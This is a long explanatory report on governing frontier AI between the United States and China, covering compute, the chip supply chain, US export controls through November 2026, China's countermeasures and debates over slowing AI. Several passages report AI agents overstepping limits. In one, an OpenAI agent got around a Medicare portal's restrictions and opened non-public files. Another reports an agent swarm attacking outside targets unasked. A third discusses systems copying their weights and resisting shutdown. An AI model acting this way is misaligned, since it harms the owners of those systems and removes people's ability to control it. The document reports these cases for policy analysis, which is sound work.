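# Governing frontier AI between rival powers: international agreements and the obstacle of the chip war

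## Why two rival states decide whether frontier AI can be governed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build these systems at very high cost. Governments and researchers have discussed international limits on them for several years, often with Cold War nuclear treaties in mind. Most proposals need both the United States and China to take part. The two countries are also fighting over the chips that frontier AI runs on, which affects what either would be willing to sign.

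### Chips and compute

Developers train an AI model by having computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of simple arithmetic repeated on a vast scale. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend, do this arithmetic in parallel. The computing power they supply is called compute.

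A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. By 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP had become the customary threshold above which regulators wanted extra scrutiny. They use training size as a proxy for what a model can do, because often nobody knows that until the training is over.

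Developers need chips in bulk, as some rough arithmetic shows. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second at its peak, and a training run might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a single chip would take about eight thousand years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while a hundred thousand chips would take about a month.

Peter Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few. Serving millions of customers takes many such clusters, but running a single copy takes very little hardware. Much of the difficulty of governing AI comes from this gap between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware needed to run one copy.

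Chips differ in power, so simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, counts in "H100-equivalents" instead. Its *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only rated speed, and a chip with weak memory or poor connections to other chips will do less useful work than its rating implies.

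### The supply chain, stage by stage

The AI chip supply chain starts with design. Nvidia, an American company, accounted for over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own chips, as does China's Huawei. Most designers rely on a separate fabrication plant, or fab, to make their chips. Fabs depend on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to make features smaller than a virus.

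The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the global hardware supply chain fragile because of this concentration.

A finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. This memory is the most expensive component, and three firms make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins memory and processor in a single package. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of both the world's supply of this memory and TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, so even a newcomer with a good design and plenty of money would have had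 to wait for supply.

Server assembly is less exclusive. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of it, alongside American firms such as Dell and Supermicro. The goods also become harder to track at this stage. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this mismatch as consistent with smuggling.

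Ownership of the servers in data centres is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known frontier developers, own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from companies like these.

The AI supply chain has several chokepoints, which are stages controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny others access. Belfield compares it with the nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three. Nearly all the chokepoints are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security. China is building its own chain around Huawei because American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC. Epoch AI expects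 Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, with memory as the tightest constraint. That could change. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* describes the stock-market success of the Chinese memory maker CXMT and a report that a state-backed Chinese company has begun to mass-produce lithography machines. However, such machines vary enormously in how finely they print, so little can be concluded from the report alone.

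### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October 2026, puts 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate is based on customs records and domestic production data. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, gives 60 to 63 percent for 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent for 2025 and 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

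An estimate based on ownership puts China's share lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the median would bring China to roughly 8 percent, not far from the newer estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on large AI clusters, warns that the Chinese numbers in that data are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems in an opaque market. China's exact share is uncertain, but nothing in these estimates suggests that it is near parity.

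No third country comes close to the United States or China in AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles. The writer Dror Poleg added up the training compute of the notable models in Epoch's database and found that nearly all of it came from the United States and China. Cost makes late entry hard. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

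### The dangers, and one small case

People who want international action usually fear loss of control, misuse or military escalation. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Barnett considers future systems that could obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts at shutdown. Misuse is a more familiar worry. Belfield attributes much of governments' early interest to the fear that frontier models would help small groups make cyber-weapons or even biological weapons. On military escalation, VOA, the American state broadcaster, describes the fear in both Washington and Beijing that an autonomous system could set off a cyberattack or a crisis that neither side intended. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both countries' leaders should learn quickly of an incident involving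 nuclear command systems.

These dangers are not equally well established. The worst forms of losing control remain forecasts, but a mild form has already crossed a border.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The portal blocked some of its requests. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said it "scaled the fence". The harm was slight. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the agent saw material including aggregate statistics and internal file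 names, but no individual's private data.

The aftermath bothered the Australian government at least as much as the breach itself. OpenAI noticed the breach on 11 August, while checking its records for misbehaviour by its models. It told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Australia's own defences had missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why.

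Australian law already forbids computer intrusion, but it gave the government no advance knowledge of the test, and the government learned of the breach only when an American company chose to write to it. A taskforce is now considering whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law is adequate for such agents. The case shows that the country harmed may not be the one with power over the developer. It does not by itself prove that China must join an agreement, because an American rule requiring prompt notice to foreign governments would have prevented much of the delay. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that this kind of unauthorised access is likely to trigger warnings between the United States and China, which agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents.

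### Why a regime without either one fails

The argument that any serious regime must include both powers is common, and Barnett's version is among the more careful. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the ability to halt frontier development. The regime he has in mind would forbid training above a set amount of compute.

If the United States stayed out of an agreement, the rules would not cover most of the world's AI compute or the companies that design most of its chips, leaving little to govern. If China stayed out, its ten percent of the compute would still be a large amount in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around two million. The hypothetical run of 10²⁶ FLOP described above would occupy a hundred thousand of them for a month. A Chinese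 developer could not simply commandeer these chips, because they are scattered among many owners and many are of weaker types. But development would continue outside the agreement, and a dangerous system would endanger everyone regardless of where it was trained.

A state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rival in both military power and trade, and its own companies and generals will warn of this. Barnett concludes that almost any sustained restraint needs mutual assurance, meaning that each side can see the other keeping to the rules. The present balance between the United States and China makes the fear of falling behind worse and leaves both reluctant to stop. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

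The people, computing work and models that a country regulates can move abroad. Researchers can take jobs in a country that does not cooperate. A developer can rent chips abroad, since the location of a supercomputer does not necessarily reveal who is using it. Model weights are the easiest to move. Those of the leading open-weight models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its owner could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. He therefore wants the rules to apply to training, when development still requires a large, visible building full of chips.

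### How far the argument reaches

The case depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of compute, and Belfield says his proposals would lose much of their purpose if it did not. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about a tenth of that in two years. More states and companies could then reach today's frontier, and an agreement between two capitals would cover less of the problem. It would also cover less if the allies each power is supposed to bring along stopped following its lead.

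Some useful rules do not need agreement between Beijing and Washington. The argument for needing both is strongest for a halt or a firm ceiling, which one defector can undo, and much weaker for ordinary safety regulation. Barnett himself grants that governments content with lower assurance can rely on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety measures. Belfield lists requirements that one government can impose on companies at home: give notice before a large training run, protect weights against theft, and report big data centres, large foreign cloud jobs and the results of safety tests. Because a few American companies own most of the world's compute, an American law of this kind would reach most of it. In some cases, domestic rules also have to come before international cooperation. Triolo points out that neither government can warn the other of serious incidents until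 its own companies must report them.

A state acting alone can also restrain its rival without the rival's consent. If it controls a chokepoint, it can refuse to sell, or sell only to buyers who accept conditions. Belfield would base a regime on this leverage, giving advanced chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI properly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in May that the chip shortage has increased American leverage. But this leverage depends on keeping a rival short of something it badly wants, which gives the rival a strong reason to build its own supply.

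People who accept that both powers matter still disagree on four questions. Would each rival gain more by keeping an agreement or by secretly breaking it? How much do the chip controls hold China back? Do those controls make a deal more likely by giving Washington something to trade, or less likely by driving China away from negotiations and towards chips that nobody else can count? And could the two sides check each other's compliance without exposing military and commercial secrets?

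## The chip controls and China's countermeasures, 2022 to 2026

The United States limits China's supply of AI chips through export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. BIS has revised its chip rules at least once a year since October 2022, usually tightening but sometimes loosening them. China has responded with its own export controls, mostly on minerals, and has pressed its companies to stop buying American chips.

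### How the licences work

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each defined by technical properties such as speed. A company that wants to send a listed chip to a restricted country must apply for a licence, and its chances depend heavily on the standard of review. BIS refuses almost every application under a presumption of denial, but weighs each one separately under case-by-case review. It can therefore open or close a market by changing the standard of review, without changing the list.

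The United States also claims authority over many goods made abroad. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that, under the foreign direct product rule, American controls can cover a product that has no American parts and never enters the United States, if its makers used American designs, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses them, so BIS can restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan for Chinese customers.

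The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds in different number formats comparable, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long.

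### Chips, tools and memory, 2022 to 2024

BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, but not older kinds of chip. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) warned that the controls' long-term effect would depend on whether allies with large chip industries adopted similar rules, because the United States was then acting alone.

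The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China under new model names, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and controlled any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also added a test of performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) to stop designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones.

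The 2023 revision also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), because BIS feared that traders there would pass chips on to China. From 17 November 2023 the requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence just as its parent did.

The US also tightened controls on chipmaking tools and memory. The 2023 rules covered more chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. On 2 December 2024 BIS imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory, a sensible target because memory is one of the supply chain's chokepoints. It also extended its authority over foreign-made tools to any that contained an American chip, and told exporters to presume that all of them did. Some of these tools now needed a licence for export to anywhere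 in China, and almost all the rest needed one for named Chinese plants. On the same day, BIS added 140 companies and other bodies to its Entity List, the blacklist of foreign buyers.

### The Diffusion Rule, the H20 and the H200

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to put every country under one system of export controls with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the first tier was exempt from licensing, the second had a presumption of approval, and the third, which included China, faced a presumption of denial. Small orders needed no licence. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained on 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls,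 New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Companies were to comply with the rule by 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, after protests from the industry and from partner countries. The administration promised a replacement, which took eighteen months to produce. The announcement left exporters unsure which older rules still applied. BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad still needed licences, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

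A companion rule from January 2025 remained in force. It requires chip plants to presume that any advanced processor they make is a controlled AI chip unless the designer has approved status or the plant can show otherwise. The rule was meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering AI chips in Taiwan under false descriptions.

US policy on direct sales to China reversed twice in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368, about 15 percent of an H100's, though its fast memory makes it useful for running finished models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, which in practice stopped sales. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which the government would take 15 percent of the revenue.

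He went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The TPP limit is just above the 20,919 of AMD's MI325X and well below the 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200.

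The conditions require the exporter to certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. Its total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that chips made in Taiwan would therefore presumably enter the United States first and incur a 25 percent import tariff.

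Under the January rule, a company could get case-by-case review for H200s going to Shanghai, but the same chips still faced a presumption of denial if they were bound for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. BIS expected only about a hundred more licence applications a year. The change is large in principle, since it covers a chip with the H100's processing power, but its practical effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many chips China lets its companies buy.

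### The rule of November 2026 on rented chips

Chinese companies could also get remote access to chips by renting computing power from someone else's data centre, often in a third country. According to the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. The 2023 rule banned unlicensed exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted.

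BIS released a rule on remote access to GPUs on 16 November 2026. Some news reports said that it took effect at once, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the date it was published in the Federal Register and took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

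Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to a combined total of more than 12,000,000 TPP across all the chips concerned. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the main target. The embargo list also includes Russia, Iran, Cuba and North Korea. One law firm counts 22 members on the list and another counts 24.

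Each H100 counts for 15,832 towards the limit of 12,000,000, so a data centre passes the limit with its 758th H100. With newer chips, fewer are needed, according to The National Law Review's estimates.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
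| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a low limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much each year without a licence. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit therefore affects many customers who are far from training a frontier model, including some who only want to run one.

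The limit applies across "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share work and resources as a single system, even if only software connects them. Otherwise a provider could have offered a Chinese client 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. The rule also covers indirect use, so if a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing power counts as Chinese.

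Suppliers must do much of the work, because they now have to know who their customers' customers are. A chip seller has to obtain the data centre's screening records, including information on whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of its clients. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide them, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The duty continues after the sale, and a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese client needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original import.

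BIS exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the system must not generate new content. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the rule's preamble contradicts this exemption, because it states that operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

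Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for any use, because BIS considers those countries likely places for chips to be diverted. American-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among approved companies. The rule also gives foreign chip plants fewer ways to show that a Chinese customer's design is harmless, and this change affects designers in some friendly countries too. Designers based in Israel, for instance, cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

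Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS will review these applications case by case, while direct sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to rent a cluster of those chips than to buy one.

The rule also does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, as The National Law Review notes, because chips in an American data centre have not left the country.

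### Whether BIS may regulate renting

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the controls, lets BIS regulate the export and transfer of items. BIS used to advise cloud companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's powers to remote access. This request suggests that BIS did not think it already had that power.

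BIS now relies on two arguments. The first is that when a data centre switches its chips to a forbidden use, the switch itself is a "transfer", which the law does cover. The second is that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always applied where a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves, though many of them had understood the old rule and the old advice to allow what they were doing.

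The first argument seems stronger because it rests on the chips themselves, and BIS has long regulated what buyers may do with controlled goods after export. It is weaker where BIS requires a licence to continue a service that a data centre was already providing, because nothing has been transferred and the use has not changed. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. Courts may have to settle the matter.

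The rule's origin was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's official name for AI, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The week before, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce may have held back to protect relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves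 To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

### Controls on models, and the bills in Congress

Until 2026, the American controls that took effect concerned hardware and the means of making it. In June 2026, a US order suspended foreign access to certain Anthropic models, extending the controls from chips to the AI systems that run on them. The order did not create a general rule for models. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights came closest to such a rule, but BIS deleted it in November.

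Congress is considering several bills that would make the chip controls harder for a president to relax. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate has not. The act would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

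The Chip Security Act would require chips to have security features that help the government find out where they end up. The chip industry opposes it. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the proposed mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible, and warned that they could damage trust in American chips abroad. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

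### China's minerals, purchases and investment

China's strongest reply has been to restrict mineral exports. It dominates the refining of several minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need, which gives it a chokepoint of its own. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips, would require licences. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced the controls on memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

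Rare earths, metals used above all in the powerful magnets inside motors, missiles and disk drives, gave China more leverage. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 percent. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with Trump, Beijing began to require licences for seven of the heavier rare earths. In October it expanded the controls, adding its own version of the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence even for goods made outside China, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value.

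Beijing has also discouraged purchases of American chips. In May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory maker. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and, according to press reports, asked large technology companies to justify their orders. Further reports that autumn described instructions to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market and to use only Chinese AI chips in new state-funded data centres. Officials gave much of this guidance privately, so its exact reach is hard to establish, but it means that Chinese companies may buy few American chips even when Washington allows the sales.

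Turning buyers away from Nvidia also gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and the state is paying to expand what they can supply. In May 2024 it set up the third round of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together. Some of the effort goes into chipmaking tools and memory, the stages that the American rules target most directly. Money alone cannot quickly replace ASML's machines or South Korean memory, but the controls have made Chinese companies much more willing to buy from local suppliers.

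### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. Each side suspended a 24 percent tariff on the other's goods and kept a 10 percent one. China deferred the October rare-earth rules and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States suspended a month-old rule that extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The truce left in place the main chip controls and the licensing requirements China had imposed on seven rare earths in April.

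The US-China trade truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The two presidents agreed in Washington in September to extend it by two months, and China formalised its part on 9 November. The truce now expires on 10 January 2027, according to the Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026). Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) reports that China has separately suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January.

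Each government complains about the other's conduct under the truce. In early November Bessent urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, singled out farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. BIS released the remote-access rule a week after the extension, on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. China's foreign ministry called the rule a breach of understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Unless the two governments extend the truce again, it will lapse more than five weeks before foreign data centres need licences for their existing Chinese clients.

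## The case for staying ahead and deterring rivals

Many Americans who worry about AI would rather rely on measures the United States can take alone or with its allies than on a promise from Beijing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to use chip controls to hold a lead over China and to spend part of that lead on safety. President Trump also wants the lead but rejects global regulation. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage the other's attempt at dominance.

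### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Two developments changed his mind. First, AI now does more of the work of building its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and he thinks progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that summer, including the AI model host Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

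His plan has three steps, and developers would keep training models throughout. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

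The second step raises the question of how far democracies can slow down if China does not. *The Race to What?* (2026), by the education writer Stefan Bauschard, reports Amodei's answer that they can slow only by the amount of their lead. Beyond that point, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would risk the loss of control that American companies were working to prevent. If the projects did keep control of their AI, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

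On this view, a lead gives developers time for safety work. If American developers were nine months ahead and both sides advanced at the same speed, the Americans could spend six months on extra safety work and still be three months ahead. If chip controls set China back by another year, the Americans would have twelve more months for that work. Theft shortens the lead, because a rival that steals a model gains months of work at once.

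For this reason Amodei wants to restrict more than chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists controls on chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Amodei believes these measures, if done well, would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of a report in China's Global Times.

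Chips matter most in the plan because a country with more of them can train larger models, run more copies and test more ideas for the next generation. Anthropic made this case in a 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, arguing that the main task for democracies is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. The company held this position well before it called for a slowdown. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that export controls had become more important after the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said access to advanced chips was the one point he wanted senators to remember.

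Amodei expects little from the third step. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes his four levels of agreement with China, which range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he considers the higher levels "unlikely". Much of the difficulty is in checking compliance. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei concedes that developers may also find ways around limits on the inputs to AI.

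At the end of November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He welcomes the new US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and supports further coordination on safety, "while also holding the line on export controls". Under his plan, then, the controls would stay in place while the two sides talk instead of being traded for an agreement, and they would remain useful if the talks fail.

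### How much safety a lead can buy

Amodei thinks that spending even an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this is far too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

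Nobody has shown how long the safety work would take, so Lifland and Amodei are both relying on judgement. Some of the evidence from inside Anthropic favours Lifland. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of the company's safety testing, has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues also report that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above ten percent. But Amodei can point out that researchers have far more to study in today's models than they had in those of 2023, so a year of research now should be worth more.

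Lifland and Amodei disagree less about what to do if diplomacy fails. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That is close to Amodei's plan. A lead is therefore useful even to people who want a treaty, although Lifland would first find out whether a treaty is possible.

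A lead also does not make Chinese systems safer. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the worst failures would not stop at the borders of Amodei's coalition. Amodei's own fear about Chinese projects supports this objection. Chip controls might delay a dangerous Chinese system, which could give others time to prepare defences, but it would still arrive without the precautions he wants American companies to take.

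### Whether the lead invites the race

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the main reason to race to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. A state would race because it expected a decisive military advantage. A rational rival with the same expectation cannot safely wait for the leader to finish, so it will cut corners to catch up or attack first. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of AI. They argue that it also endangers liberal democracy at home, since whoever controlled such a system would hold enormous power. In their view, each state would prefer joint restraint if it could trust the other to hold back.

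Bauschard applies the same reasoning to Amodei's lead. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about companies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that although Anthropic hopes its example will spread good safety practices, its race to superintelligence also induces competitors to race.

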